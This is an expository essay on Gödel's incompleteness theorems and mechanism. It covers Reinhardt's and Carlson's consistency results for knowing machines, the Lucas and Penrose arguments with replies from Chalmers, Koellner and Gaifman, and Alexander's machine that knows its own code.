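Step 1 doesn't depend on her knowing the equivalence, so e is not in W_e. Step 2 fails because she may lack one of the premises. She cannot know the conclusion, because if she could, the equivalence would put e in W_e. She can't know the opposite either, since it is false. "e is not in W_e" is therefore a true sentence of arithmetic that she can never prove or refute. It is about an ordinary program that goes through all her mathematics and prints the index of each program that she has proved never prints its own index. The program never prints its own index, e, because she never proves that it won't.

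This gives a definite example of Gödel's second alternative, a mathematical question that the mind can never answer. In 1986 Reinhardt showed that epistemic arithmetic with a truth predicate proves Gödel's disjunction.

Under the strong thesis she can follow this reasoning herself. She knows that some program lists what she can know, and she can work out that there is some number e for which "e is not in W_e" is true but she cannot know it. To derive a contradiction, she would have to know the equivalence for a particular number. When she reasons "let e be the index of such a program", the letter e is only a temporary label, much like Benacerraf's "Fred", so she can conclude only that some number has the property.

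She could never identify an example. Suppose she knew that 7,301 is not in W_7301 and that she cannot know this. Knowledge is factive, so both halves would be true. But she would know the first half, which would make the second half false. Similarly, the author of a long book can be sure that it contains a misprint she will never notice, but she can't point to one.

### Reinhardt's proof for the weak thesis

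One argument against the strong thesis has failed, but another might succeed. To show that no argument from the axioms can refute it, logicians look for an interpretation of K that makes both the axioms and the thesis true. Reading K as "is true" makes the axioms true but the weak thesis false, because no program lists exactly the truths of arithmetic.

Reinhardt used an idea he credits to the logician Martin Löb. The idea is to take a sound formal system F (he used Peano arithmetic with a truth predicate) and read Kφ as "φ, and F proves φ".

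The words "φ, and" are needed, even though whatever F proves is true, because the mathematician must also know factivity. On this reading, that means F must prove it. If Kφ meant only "F proves φ", then F would have to prove "if F proves φ, then φ" for every φ. When φ is 0 = 1, this amounts to Con(F), which F does not prove. With the extra words, factivity becomes "if φ, and F proves φ, then φ", which is a truth of logic that F proves.

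The other axioms also hold on this reading. Since F is sound, the extra words do not change which sentences of arithmetic the mathematician can know. These are exactly the sentences F proves, and some program lists them, so the weak thesis is true. Reinhardt had shown that epistemic arithmetic, even with a truth predicate, is consistent with the weak thesis.

Reinhardt also wanted to prove that the strong thesis is consistent. He claimed a proof in a first version of the paper, but the logician Andrej Scedrov found a mistake in it, and Reinhardt published the claim as a conjecture. He and Dick de Jongh had noticed that Löb's reading could not establish this consistency for any choice of F. Under the strong thesis, the mathematician knows that there is a true sentence of a certain form that she cannot know. On Löb's reading, F then proves that some true sentence is not both true and provable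 in F, and so that some sentence is not provable in F. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so F would have proved its own consistency. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent F with enough arithmetic.

### Carlson's proof for the strong thesis

Timothy Carlson settled the conjecture in *Knowledge, machines, and the consistency of Reinhardt's strong mechanistic thesis* (2000), which proved that the strong thesis is consistent with epistemic arithmetic. Koellner states the result for the version with a truth predicate as well.

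Carlson starts from a theory T, which consists of epistemic arithmetic, the claim that some program lists what can be known (stated one formula at a time), and each of these axioms with K in front of it. K is then read as "T proves". The knower is therefore a machine that lists T's theorems, and it knows that it is a machine because that claim is one of them. Carlson still has to show that all of T's axioms are true on this reading.

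Most of the axioms cause little trouble. If T proves φ → ψ and also proves φ, it proves ψ. Some program lists T's theorems, because a machine can check T's axioms and proofs. *Fast-collapsing theories* (Alexander 2013) explains that factivity was the one axiom that needed Carlson's advanced methods. On this reading, factivity means that whatever T proves is true. Proving this requires showing that T's axioms are true, but factivity is one of those axioms, so the argument is circular. Starting with simple sentences and working up to complicated ones doesn't help, because even the instance "if T proves 1 = 0, then 1 = 0" is true only if the whole of T is consistent.

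Carlson removed the circularity by dividing knowledge into stages, replacing the single symbol K with a symbol K^α for each stage α. A sentence counts as known at stage α if it follows from the axioms that mention only stages before α. The axiom "if K^α φ, then φ" is therefore only about axioms concerned with earlier stages, so one can prove the axioms true one stage at a time, relying only on earlier stages.

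The stages are ordinals, which continue the counting numbers beyond the finite. After the finite numbers 0, 1, 2, ... comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, later ω·2 (two copies of the counting numbers, one after the other), then ω·3, and eventually larger ordinals. Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so one can prove something for all ordinals by showing that it holds at each one if it holds at all earlier ones.

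The original theory, however, has no stages, and its single symbol K can apply to sentences that already contain K. In the version with stages, the outer symbol in such a sentence needs a later stage than the inner one. For example, the axiom that she knows what she knows becomes "if K^α φ, then K^β K^α φ", with β later than α. Carlson had to show that for suitable stages the difference between earlier and later doesn't matter before he could erase the stage marks.

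In a simplified case, suppose that a proof uses axioms mentioning stages 3, ω + 5 and ω + 9, but its conclusion mentions only stage 3. We can replace ω + 5 with 4 and ω + 9 with 5 throughout. If the axioms hold for any stages in the right order, the altered axioms are still axioms and the proof is still correct. The replacement doesn't change the conclusion, so the conclusion already followed from axioms about finite stages. A similar replacement is always possible, because any proof uses only finitely many axioms and there are always enough finite numbers to substitute. Logicians say that knowledge "collapses", meaning that later stages add nothing new about earlier ones.

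*Self-referential theories* (Alexander 2020) presents a version of Carlson's own construction in which some of the axioms also record which stages collapse into which. A replacement must then preserve a further relation between ordinals as well as their order. Roughly, two ordinals are related in this way if any finite pattern found below the larger one also occurs below the smaller. There are enough ordinals for such replacements below ε₀, the first ordinal that cannot be reached from ω by repeated addition, multiplication and exponentiation, and below its multiples ε₀·2, ε₀·3 and so on. A sentence that mentions only stages below one of these multiples is known at that stage if and only if it is known at the next multiple. This allowed Carlson to erase the stage marks and recover the original theory, with all its axioms true.

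The difficulty depends on how much the mathematician knows about her own knowledge. Alexander proved a weaker version of Carlson's theorem in which multiples of ω are enough, much as in the simplified example. That version drops axiom 4 and restricts what she knows about axiom 2, but it keeps factivity in full.

The axioms of Carlson's machine are published, so anyone who follows the construction can program a computer to list the machine's theorems. The machine can prove that some program lists everything it knows, but it cannot prove this of the program on that computer, or of any other particular program. A human logician who has read Carlson's proof therefore knows something about the machine that the machine cannot know. This does not show that people surpass all machines, because a different machine could list Carlson's theorem too.

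### What the consistency theorems establish

The theorems show that the axioms of epistemic arithmetic and truth alone cannot prove either that the mind is not a machine or that it cannot know that it is one. According to Koellner, these axioms seem to cover everything that Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, in his early work on the subject, assume in their arguments against mechanism. He is cautious because neither of them states all his assumptions. Refuting mechanism would require stronger assumptions or a new framework.

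The theorems don't show that mechanism is true. A consistent theory can be false, and Peano arithmetic with the added axiom not-Con(PA) is an example. The same axioms about K are consistent with the weak thesis being false, because they all hold if K means "is true", and no program lists the truths of arithmetic. Carlson's machine is one possible knower, designed to satisfy the axioms, and it provides no evidence about how people come to know mathematics. Koellner doubts that the notion of an idealised mathematician is coherent, and adopts it only for the sake of argument.

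It is hard to find an extra assumption that would refute mechanism without taking that conclusion for granted. Suppose we add that the mathematician can determine, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. The weak thesis is then false, because no program can do this. But Koellner objects that nobody is entitled to assume this, since it trivially contains the conclusion. His example is the system formed by adding the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to Peano arithmetic. If the hypothesis were false, Peano arithmetic could refute it by calculation, so the combined system is consistent exactly if the hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether it was true when Koellner wrote in 2018, and even a proof would establish the consistency of only one of infinitely many systems.

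## Lucas's reply: a machine that cannot be named explains nothing

Carlson's machine knows that it runs some program but can never prove which one. Lucas had argued, 32 years before Carlson's theorem, that a mechanist who says this about people has said nothing. He made the argument in *Satan stultified* (Lucas 2003), his reply to Benacerraf, first published in January 1968.

Lucas complains that Benacerraf turned a dialogue into a proof. In the dialogue, the mechanist must first name a definite machine, and Lucas then answers with its Gödel sentence. He agrees with Benacerraf that some other machine might do equally well, but if the mechanist names that machine instead, Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence too. He claims only that he differs from each machine, not that he outdoes all of them together, and one Gödel sentence is enough to show that he differs from a given machine.

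A mechanist who names no machine cannot lose this game. Lucas compares him to a card player who holds his cards so close to his chest that he never plays them. The mechanist tells Lucas that Lucas is a machine and, when asked which one, answers "yourself". Lucas says mechanism should worry people only if their programs could in principle be known and used to predict and explain everything they do. In a 1990 lecture, *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (Lucas 2003), which looks back on his 1961 paper of the same name, he adds that someone who may not look inside a sealed box has no reason to think it contains a machine rather than a little man. He puts the demand most bluntly in a 1996 talk, *The Gödelian Argument* (Lucas 2003). He says he cannot be a Turing machine in general, so if he is one, he must be "a particular definite machine", and it must in principle be possible to know which.

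He also thinks the mechanist's position has a logical defect, which he calls omega-inconsistency. The mechanist holds that some program is Lucas's, although for each particular program there is an argument that it is not.

### Refuting machines one at a time

To win a round of the dialogue, Lucas must know that the named machine is consistent, and he gets this premise from the mechanist. An inconsistent machine proves everything and so cannot model a mind, so anyone who seriously proposes machine M has to vouch for its consistency. If the mechanist hesitates, Lucas asks whether M can prove its own Gödel sentence. If it can, M is inconsistent and is ruled out. If it can't, M fails to prove at least one sentence, so it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and Lucas can assert it.

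This works well against an opponent who claims to know all about M, but it changes how Lucas comes to know the sentence. He now accepts it on someone's word, whereas mechanism, stated precisely, is a thesis about what a mathematician can prove. Gaifman (2000), in *What Gödel's Incompleteness Result Does and Does Not Show*, imagines a superior being telling us that a certain program produces exactly the mathematics humans are capable of. Anyone who believes this will probably conclude that the program is consistent. But that conclusion doesn't come from mathematical reasoning, so it isn't an example of human mathematics going beyond the program.

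Lucas might answer that he avoids the word "prove" and speaks of what he can produce as true, which could include things he has learned from other people. But then a fair contest has to let the machine hear the same things. Lewis (1979), in *Lucas Against Mechanism II*, works out what happens if it does. Suppose that Lucas really is M, and that someone tells him so and hands him the program. He responds by adding to his usual arithmetic a sentence which says that M's output is consistent. There are two things this sentence could mean:

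- It may be about M's usual output, before anyone accused M of anything. Then it is true, and Lucas has good reason to believe it. But M has now been accused too, and can add the same sentence without contradiction, because the sentence doesn't cover the enlarged output.
- It may be about M's output after the accusation, which includes this very sentence. Then the second incompleteness theorem makes the enlarged output inconsistent and the sentence false. Lucas has no good argument that it is true, since he would have to assume its truth to show that the enlarged output is consistent.

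In neither case has he refuted the accusation.

Lucas faces a further difficulty if he wants a reply ready for every machine. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, supposes that a mechanical rule supplies the replies. For each number n, the rule gives a sentence that machine n does not list, provided that machine n is consistent. A program that applies the rule to every number in turn and lists all the replies is itself one of the machines, say machine k. Machine k therefore lists Lucas's reply to machine k. This can happen only if machine k is inconsistent, so Lucas's replies, taken together, are inconsistent. The proof doesn't require the replies to be Gödel sentences, or even to be true.

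Lucas could avoid the problem by replying only to consistent machines. But Krajewski points out that no program lists exactly the consistent machines, so a mechanist who could always identify them correctly would already have powers that no machine has, which is what Lucas set out to prove. Lucas says he needs a warranty of consistency only for machines that someone seriously proposes. That is reasonable, but it means he can refute only machines whose consistency somebody is in a position to know, and his own program, if he has one, might not be among them. He also denies that he follows a fixed rule. He says that once people understand the Gödelian argument, they can use ingenuity to adapt it to new cases. That may be true, but he would still need to explain to a mechanist why no program could be equally ingenious.

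### The charge of omega-inconsistency

A theory is omega-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property, and also proves of each number separately that it lacks the property. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom not-Con(PA) is an example. It proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It also proves, by calculation, that 0 doesn't code such a proof, nor does 1, nor 2, and so on. No contradiction follows, because any one proof can use only finitely many of these facts. But the theory can't be true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, …, because it proves that some number codes such a proof and also rules out each of them.

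Mechanists would have a serious problem if they had to reason like this, but Benacerraf's argument does not require it. The argument shows only that, whatever n is, a mathematician cannot prove "I am number n". Lucas needs her to be able to prove "I am not number n" for every n. She may well be able to prove this for many wrong numbers, but if she is in fact number 7,301, she cannot prove "I am not number 7,301", because that statement is false and she proves only truths.

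Peano arithmetic provides a harmless example of the same situation. Let d be 0 if PA is consistent and 1 if it is not. PA proves that d is either 0 or 1. It does not prove that d is 0, because that would amount to proving Con(PA), and it does not prove that d is not 0, because that is false. PA therefore proves that d exists without proving which number it is, and nobody thinks this makes PA omega-inconsistent.

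Lucas gets from the weaker claim to the stronger one by saying that he could check whatever the mechanist asserts about a named program. If the assertions are true, he writes, "then I shall know that they are". One of these assertions is that Lucas can prove everything the program lists. As with the stranger's computer, he could confirm each sentence as it appears and still have no proof that he can prove them all. Assuming that he can recognise every truth of this kind credits him with an ability that no program has.

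If the mathematician is a machine, she cannot even rule out all the wrong programs. For any program p, there is another program that runs p and, if p stops, lists exactly what she can prove. If p never stops, this second program lists nothing, so it isn't hers. If she could rule out every program that isn't hers, a machine with her output could be used to identify every program that never stops, and Turing's work of 1936 implies that no machine can do that.

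The charge of omega-inconsistency does not apply to Carlson's theory. In the model he used, as Alexander presents it, the numbers are the ordinary ones and all of Carlson's axioms are true, including the claim that some program lists what the machine can know. An omega-inconsistent theory is never true of the ordinary numbers. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, defines an omega-consistent theory as one that has a model with the ordinary numbers. The machine's program has an ordinary number, and the machine never proves that this number is the wrong one.

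Lucas also wrote that he could be absolutely sure that he didn't know himself to be any particular machine only if he were not a machine. Carlson's machine is a counterexample, because it can know that there is no program it knows to be its own. The refutation of the super-strong thesis proves this from axioms that the machine knows. A mechanist can therefore say "some program, and I can't know which" without any logical fault, though this doesn't show that Lucas is a machine.

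### What an unnamed program still implies

A position can be free of logical faults and still be uninteresting. But mathematicians often prove that something exists without being able to produce it, and they don't generally consider such theorems empty.

In the game of Chomp, for example, two players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar of more than one square. A player chooses a square and eats it together with every remaining square that is neither below it nor to its left. Whoever eats the bottom left square loses. The first player can always win. If the second player could always win, they would have a winning reply when the first player starts by eating only the top right square. But every opening bite includes the top right square, so the first player could have opened with that reply and left the second player in the same losing position. So the second player can't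 always win, and in a finite game without draws this means that the first player can. The proof doesn't show where to bite, but we can still use it to predict that the first player will win if both play perfectly.

The comparison is limited, because a long enough search would find the winning bite for any given bar, but no amount of work would give a mathematician a proof that a certain program is hers. Mathematicians called intuitionists accept that a number with some property exists only if there is a method for finding one, so they might sympathise with Lucas's demand for a named machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Crispin Wright argued in 1995 that an intuitionist, at least, can use Lucas's argument and overcome the worry about consistency. Intuitionists would be awkward allies for Lucas, though, because his question to the mechanist relies on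 every machine being either consistent or inconsistent, which they don't grant in general.

Mechanism has definite consequences even if nobody can name the program. One finite program could list all the theorems that people could ever prove, including those that follow from axioms nobody has yet thought of. There would also be true sentences about whole numbers that nobody could ever prove. Gödel believed that human reason can in principle settle every mathematical question, so the mechanist disagrees with him, even though the mechanist can't prove that any particular question is unanswerable.

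It would also follow that a computer could, in principle, match human mathematicians. Krajewski separates the claim that the mind works like a computer from the weaker claim that a computer could get the same results. He then narrows the weaker claim to one task, establishing that certain equations have no whole-number solutions. If a computer could match people at even this task, the mind would not have the superiority that Lucas and Penrose claim for it. Krajewski also cites the logician Emil Post, who concluded in 1941 that the argument against mechanism was invalid. In Post's view, it shows only that people cannot build a machine that matches all of their own thinking. Even this is too strong, because people might build such a machine by luck or by trial and error without being able to prove that they had.

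Mechanism may even meet Lucas's own condition, that the program could in principle be known and used for prediction. The theorems limit what Lucas can prove about his program, but they do not prevent someone else from having it, running it and announcing each of his theorems before he proves it. A being with stronger axioms might also prove that the program is consistent, as second-order arithmetic proves the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Such a being would give Lucas good reason to worry about his case against mechanism, even if he could not check its proofs.

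Lucas's complaint is fairer when aimed at people who say only that the mind is a machine. Kashtan (2020) quotes Shapiro's view that there is "no plausible mechanistic thesis on offer that is sufficiently precise" for the incompleteness theorems to undermine. Reinhardt's weak thesis is precise, but only because it concerns an idealised mathematician. Lucas is also right that a sealed box gives nobody a reason to believe there is a machine inside, so a mechanist needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the study of the brain. This counts against believing mechanism without evidence, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to believe.

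### Gaifman's comparison with Spinoza

Gaifman calls a formal system recognisably valid if people can recognise that it faithfully describes their own mathematical reasoning, or is derived from such descriptions, and therefore accept its theorems. No recognisably valid system covers all of human mathematics, for the reason Gödel gave in 1951, but some other system might.

Lucas thought that if his program were too complicated for him to read, other mathematicians and computers could help him, a suggestion he owed in part to the Oxford philosopher Michael Dummett. Gaifman explains why their help would not be enough. If each mathematician works by an algorithm, a group of them exchanging ideas is a network of programs, which amounts to one large program, so the theorems apply to the whole group. To be convinced on mathematical grounds that a program is consistent, people have to understand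 how it works, as they understand that a certain procedure adds numbers. They could not understand their own program in this way, even with unlimited time and memory.

This reminded Gaifman of Spinoza, who held that people's actions are determined in advance and that people feel free because they cannot grasp their own nature. Spinoza could recognise this general truth, but no human being could know the full theory of how the determination works. Gaifman says that people can likewise entertain the possibility that some program accounts for all their mathematics, but can never know how it works. The comparison helps answer the charge of emptiness. Spinoza's determinism plainly has content, since defenders of free will deny it, including Lucas, who wrote *The Freedom of the Will*.

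Gaifman sometimes claims more than the mathematics supports. He says that people would be machines unable to recognise that they are machines, but Carlson's machine does know that it is one. The phrase "never know how it works" is also true only if "know" means understanding the program well enough to prove that it is consistent. Gödel allowed that people might know its physical workings completely.

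Gaifman's second parallel is with the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that psychology can never become fully precise. In both cases, Gaifman says, the reason is that the person who constructs the theory is also its subject. Researchers can speculate about how reasoning works and confirm some general features, but they can't have the theory in full detail. This restricts most of psychology very little. The theorems rule out a proof that a particular program yields exactly the mathematics its owner can prove, but they don't limit theories of memory, eyesight or how children learn to count. So the person who told Benacerraf that psychology was impossible was too pessimistic.

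### Explanations that a mind can verify for itself

Part of Lucas's complaint stands if an explanation of a mind is acceptable only when that mind can prove it. A mathematician who is a machine, and who can know that she proves only truths, could never have such an explanation of her own mathematical ability. At best she could know, as Carlson's machine does, that some program accounts for it.

But giving up mechanism would not satisfy Lucas's demand for an explanation either. Reinhardt showed that even a mind that is not a machine cannot identify any definition in the language of epistemic arithmetic as a description of its own knowledge. Lucas more or less accepts this about himself, saying that he can recognise particular truths but cannot produce a formula that covers all cases. If an explanation has to be a complete description that the mind can prove correct, he has none to offer in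 place of the mechanist's.

Lucas could reply that he never promised an explanation. In the 1996 talk he distinguishes explaining natural events by regularities from explaining people's actions by reasons, and mechanists promise the first kind of explanation. But scientists support explanations of that kind with evidence, and a physiologist doesn't need a mathematical proof that the heart is a pump. By that standard, a mathematician could test a proposed program against the theorems she actually proves, and the incompleteness theorems don't rule this out.

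## Penrose's reply: mathematicians would recognise their own algorithm as sound

Roger Penrose accepts that Gödel's theorems leave room for a program that people could not recognise as their own, but he argues that nobody should believe that such a program exists. He learned the details of the theorems as a graduate student, when he sat in on a logic course at Cambridge in 1952 or 1953. Penrose (1996) recalls that before the course he had probably been close to thinking that the mind is a computer, and that it had disturbed him that some mathematical truths might be beyond human reason. The course was a relief, because he took Gödel to have shown how people can go beyond any system of rules, "so long as those rules could themselves be trusted".

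In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose concludes that no "knowably sound algorithm" lies behind the way people find out mathematical truths. An algorithm is a procedure that a program can carry out. By including "knowably", Penrose concedes Gödel and Benacerraf's point that people might still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound. Nine critics discussed the book in the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose noted in his reply that none of them had disputed his conclusion. They disagreed with the book's third chapter, where he argues that the possibility he had conceded is not credible.

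### What a sound algorithm misses

Penrose works with mathematical sentences he calls P-sentences, each of which states that a particular computation never stops. Every consistency sentence is equivalent to a P-sentence, because a program can search for a contradiction and stop if it finds one.

Suppose that mathematicians use an algorithm A to establish P-sentences. Given two numbers q and n, A stops if it establishes that program q never stops on input n, and otherwise it keeps running. A is sound if it never stops by mistake. When A is given the same number n twice, its behaviour depends only on n, so some program, say program k, does on each input n what A does when given n twice.

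When the input is k itself, program k does whatever A does when it checks whether program k stops on input k. If A stopped, program k would stop too, and A would be wrong. So if A is sound, program k never stops on input k, and A never establishes this. Anyone who knows that A is sound can use this reasoning to learn a P-sentence that A never establishes. So such a person cannot be using only A.

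### How much people could know about the algorithm

Penrose divides the possibilities according to what people could know about the algorithm behind their mathematics:

- They could know the algorithm, and know that it is the one behind their mathematics.
- They could know the algorithm but not know that it has this role.
- They could not know the algorithm at all.

If people knew both the algorithm and its role, they could infer that it is sound, since they take their mathematics to be sound. They would then know a P-sentence that the algorithm cannot establish. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, grants that this inference is straightforward but sees very little reason to think people could have the knowledge it requires. They can't find out by introspection which formal system they are. Brain science might tell them, but then they would be using information from outside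 the system, and using such information to learn that the system is consistent involves no contradiction.

Someone who knew the algorithm but not its role would be like Benacerraf's mathematician with the stranger's computer, a case Penrose discusses in section 3.3 of the book. He also considers an algorithm that people could not know at all, and asks how it could have come into existence.

### The argument of section 3.3

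Suppose that a formal system F proves exactly the mathematical sentences that people can establish, and that someone gives them its axioms and rules. They don't know that F has anything to do with them. Penrose argues that they would still come to see that F is sound:

1. Each axiom of F is also a theorem of F. People can establish every theorem of F, so they can see that each axiom is true.
2. They can also see that each rule leads from truths only to truths. It is very implausible that human reasoning relies on rules that people regard as "fundamentally dubious".
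3. If the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, every theorem is true. People therefore know that F is sound.
4. A sound system is consistent, so they also know Con(F). By the second incompleteness theorem, F does not prove it.
5. F was supposed to prove everything they can establish, so there is no such system.

The argument describes very well how mathematicians come to trust Peano arithmetic. They accept its axioms and the rules of logic, and conclude that it never leads to a contradiction. The second step is also somewhat persuasive. A rule might, for example, let people delete every seventh symbol of a theorem and assert what is left. If the rule never led to a falsehood, they would want to know why, and they would be unlikely to have relied on it all along without noticing.

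### Chalmers's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers agrees with Penrose that human reasoning may be sound underneath, even though people make slips. But he objects to the assumption that F is a set of axioms and rules that people can inspect. F is supposed to stand for any computation, so it might be a simulation of a whole human brain. Such a simulation takes in a statement, works on it for a long time and outputs "yes" or "no".

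No part of the algorithm has to correspond to an axiom or a rule of inference. An artificial neural network, for example, turns a statement into numbers, combines them with many stored numbers through repeated rounds of arithmetic, and turns the result into an answer. An engineer can understand every multiplication and still not know whether the network will ever output "yes" for a false statement.

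Craig's theorem still turns any program that lists theorems into an equivalent formal system. Chalmers points out that nobody could use Gödel's theorem against Turing machines without Craig's theorem. But the equivalent system's rules may be about as complex as the original program.

Craig's own construction keeps the rules of ordinary logic and puts the complexity into the axioms, which repeat the program's nth sentence n times. For a brain simulation, checking one axiom could require running the simulation until it has approved n sentences. A mathematician could accept any particular axiom, because it only repeats something she can establish. But there are infinitely many axioms, and in general she knows only that the simulation approves the sentences they repeat. To know that all the axioms are true, she must already know that the simulation never approves a falsehood. Penrose's third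 step therefore assumes what he needs to prove.

People may call a rule "dubious" because they have a reason to think it goes wrong, or because it is too complicated for them to judge. Chalmers thinks the procedures governing the brain are simply too complicated to judge. Most people can recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, and they don't doubt this ability when they learn that they can't explain how they do it.

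He adds that most of a mathematician's rules could be transparent to her. She can add Con(PA) to Peano arithmetic, then add the consistency sentence of the enlarged system, and so on. After all the finite stages she can collect the results and continue through ω, ω + 1 and beyond. To go further she needs descriptions of larger and larger ordinals, and she must be sure that each description picks out an ordinal. At some point the descriptions become too complicated for her to check. A rule that covered everything she can do would have to extend exactly to that point. She might follow it soundly without being able to see that it is sound, although nothing in her everyday mathematics would be mysterious.

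### Penrose's answer

In his reply, Penrose says he never meant section 3.3 to prove that such an algorithm is logically impossible. He calls it T, for the theorem-proving machine that Gödel had been unable to rule out, and says he only wanted to show that T is "a very far-fetched possibility indeed". He allows that T sounds less far-fetched if one describes its consequences differently. If T exists, there are equations that people can never settle, which does not seem out of the question to him.

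Penrose still thinks T is improbable. People who trust the standard axioms of set theory can also accept that those axioms are consistent, which the axioms themselves do not prove. T would have to produce that consistency statement and many subtler ones, and Penrose finds it hard to see how natural selection or deliberate engineering could have put such an ability into an algorithm. He also insists that T could be written in terms familiar to logicians, even if it did not start out that way. In his view, only someone already convinced that the mind is a computer would expect T to exist.

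The point about rewriting T doesn't answer Chalmers, because the logician's version that Craig's theorem provides is no easier to understand. Penrose is right that nobody has shown that T exists, but he set out to show that the mind is not a machine, so he has to rule T out. If T is merely improbable, whether the mind is a machine depends on evidence about brains and evolution, and Gödel's theorems don't settle it.

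Penrose complains that his critics keep imagining one mathematician who finds her own personal algorithm, perhaps an almost unimaginably complicated one, when he means the methods of proof that mathematicians share. He believes that mathematicians are "really doing what they think they are doing", and not blindly following some unfathomable algorithm, so all their methods should be knowable. This fits mathematical practice, because a proof persuades other people only if they can check each step. But any one proof uses finitely many principles, so people may understand every principle they ever use without having a description of all the principles they could come to accept. Gödel had already allowed for this when he imagined a person who finds each axiom evident on reaching it.

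In *Consciousness Involves Noncomputable Ingredients*, Penrose considers how algorithms too complicated to know might be produced. He distinguishes top-down algorithms, which follow a definite procedure known to solve a particular problem, from bottom-up ones, which gradually improve by learning from experience. Many people think the brain works bottom-up, and he applies Gödel's argument to both kinds. If engineers built a robot that could do mathematics, its finished program might be beyond anyone's understanding, but the engineers would know the methods that produced it, such as neural networks and simulated evolution. Otherwise, he says, there would be "no point in people actually trying to do AI". He argues that anyone who knew these methods could construct the formal system that corresponds to the robot's mathematics.

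A complete record of the training, including the starting numbers, the data and every random choice, would determine the program. Someone could repeat the training from it and get the same result, so the record is a transparent name in Benacerraf's sense. A robot with this record could write down its own consistency sentence, but to prove it, the robot would have to show that the training produced a program that never accepts a contradiction. Even a training method that is easy to understand may not guarantee this. Penrose has a second argument, in which a mathematician supposes that she is a particular system and works out what follows. Chalmers thinks this argument fails because it assumes that she knows she is sound.

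### Recognising every sound system

In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, Koellner says that mathematicians with a general ability to tell which systems are consistent would in effect have an oracle, an unfailing source of correct answers, for a class of arithmetical truths. The class consists of Penrose's P-sentences and the sentences equivalent to them.

Someone who could always tell whether a formal system is consistent could also always tell whether a program ever stops. For any program p, we can add to Peano arithmetic the axiom "p never stops". If p never stops, the axiom is true and the new system is consistent. If p does stop, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does, since a proof can follow p's steps until it stops, so the new system contradicts itself. Turing showed that no program can always tell whether a program stops, which is why Koellner objects that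 assuming someone has this ability begs the question.

Penrose's argument in section 3.3 seems to need much less, because it concerns only a system whose every theorem people can establish. Yet if people could recognise every such system as sound, they would again have the oracle. Suppose we add one clause to Peano arithmetic: if program p stops after exactly n steps, then "0 = 1 and 0 = 1 and … and 0 = 1", with n copies, is also an axiom. A machine can check whether a sentence is such an axiom by counting the copies and running p for that many steps. If p never stops, the clause adds nothing, and people can establish every theorem of the system. But to see from this description that the system is sound, they must know that p never stops.

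Penrose could answer that nobody reasons with such a peculiar clause, and that without it the system is just Peano arithmetic, which people recognise as sound. That is true of this example, but if people are machines, the system that covers all their mathematics has no equivalent version they could recognise as sound. Section 3.3 gives no independent reason to think it must have one.

Koellner's example was Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis. The logician Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis can take the form of a P-sentence. In Jeffrey Lagarias's 2002 version, the program searches for a whole number whose divisors add up to more than the value of a certain formula, and the hypothesis is true if and only if the search never succeeds. Koellner expected Lucas and Penrose to answer that an idealised mathematician could find out whether the hypothesis is true, even though nobody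 had done so by 2018.

The example no longer works, because mathematicians now know that Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis is consistent. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had discovered working with Claude, the company's AI model. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct, after several independent programs had checked them.

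Nobody has to understand how Claude works to trust this proof, because Lean checks every step by known rules. Two of the checking programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee assumes the axioms of set theory, which people must accept on other grounds. A model whose proofs must all pass such a check can prove only theorems of the checker's logic. Mathematicians sometimes also accept new axioms, and a procedure nobody can survey might play a part in how they do so.

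Anyone who said in 2018 that mathematicians could settle the Riemann hypothesis was right. But Koellner had chosen it only as a representative case, and no program can correctly settle the consistency of every system, however many famous problems it solves. The proof is also not an example of people surpassing every formal system, because the hypothesis is a theorem of the logic that Lean checks. A simple program that lists all the theorems of that logic would eventually have reached it.

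## A third view: what a machine cannot know is that it is sound

Benacerraf, Lucas and Penrose all assume that a mathematician knows that whatever she proves is true. Without this assumption, they have no argument that she couldn't know her own program. Alexander shows this by constructing a machine that knows exactly which program it runs. Everything the machine knows is true, but it doesn't know this. Chalmers goes further and argues that no reasoner, machine or not, can be mathematically certain of its own soundness.

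### A machine that knows its own code

In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander writes down a set of axioms, Σ(n), for each number n. Here Kφ means that the machine knows φ. Σ(n) contains:

- Peano arithmetic and the axioms about K, as in epistemic arithmetic, but without factivity (the axiom that whatever is known is true)
- for each sentence φ, the statement that the machine knows φ if and only if φ is in W_n
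- each of these axioms with K in front, any number of times

According to the second item, program n lists exactly what the machine knows. For many numbers n, this leads to a contradiction. For example, if program n stops without listing anything, Σ(n) implies both that the machine knows nothing and that it knows that 1 + 1 = 2.

Alexander uses Kleene's recursion theorem to find a number for which the statement is true. Given any n, a program can write out the axioms of Σ(n) and list everything that follows from them. By Kleene's theorem, some program does this with its own index n, so the set it lists, W_n, is exactly the set of consequences of Σ(n).

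Self-reference of this kind can produce a false axiom, as it does when a program adds its own consistency sentence to Peano arithmetic. So Alexander checks that every axiom of Σ(n) is true when Kφ means "φ follows from Σ(n)":

- Induction holds for every property of the ordinary numbers, including properties defined with K, so the axioms of arithmetic are true.
- Every truth of logic follows from Σ(n), so the machine knows it. If φ → ψ and φ both follow, so does ψ.
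- If φ follows from Σ(n), it follows from finitely many axioms. Σ(n) also contains each of those axioms with K in front, and it implies that the machine knows the logical step from them to φ. So Kφ follows too, as the axiom about knowing that one knows requires.
- The machine knows φ exactly if φ follows from Σ(n), which is exactly when program n lists φ.
- If Σ(n) contains an axiom KA, it also contains A, so A follows from Σ(n) and KA is true.

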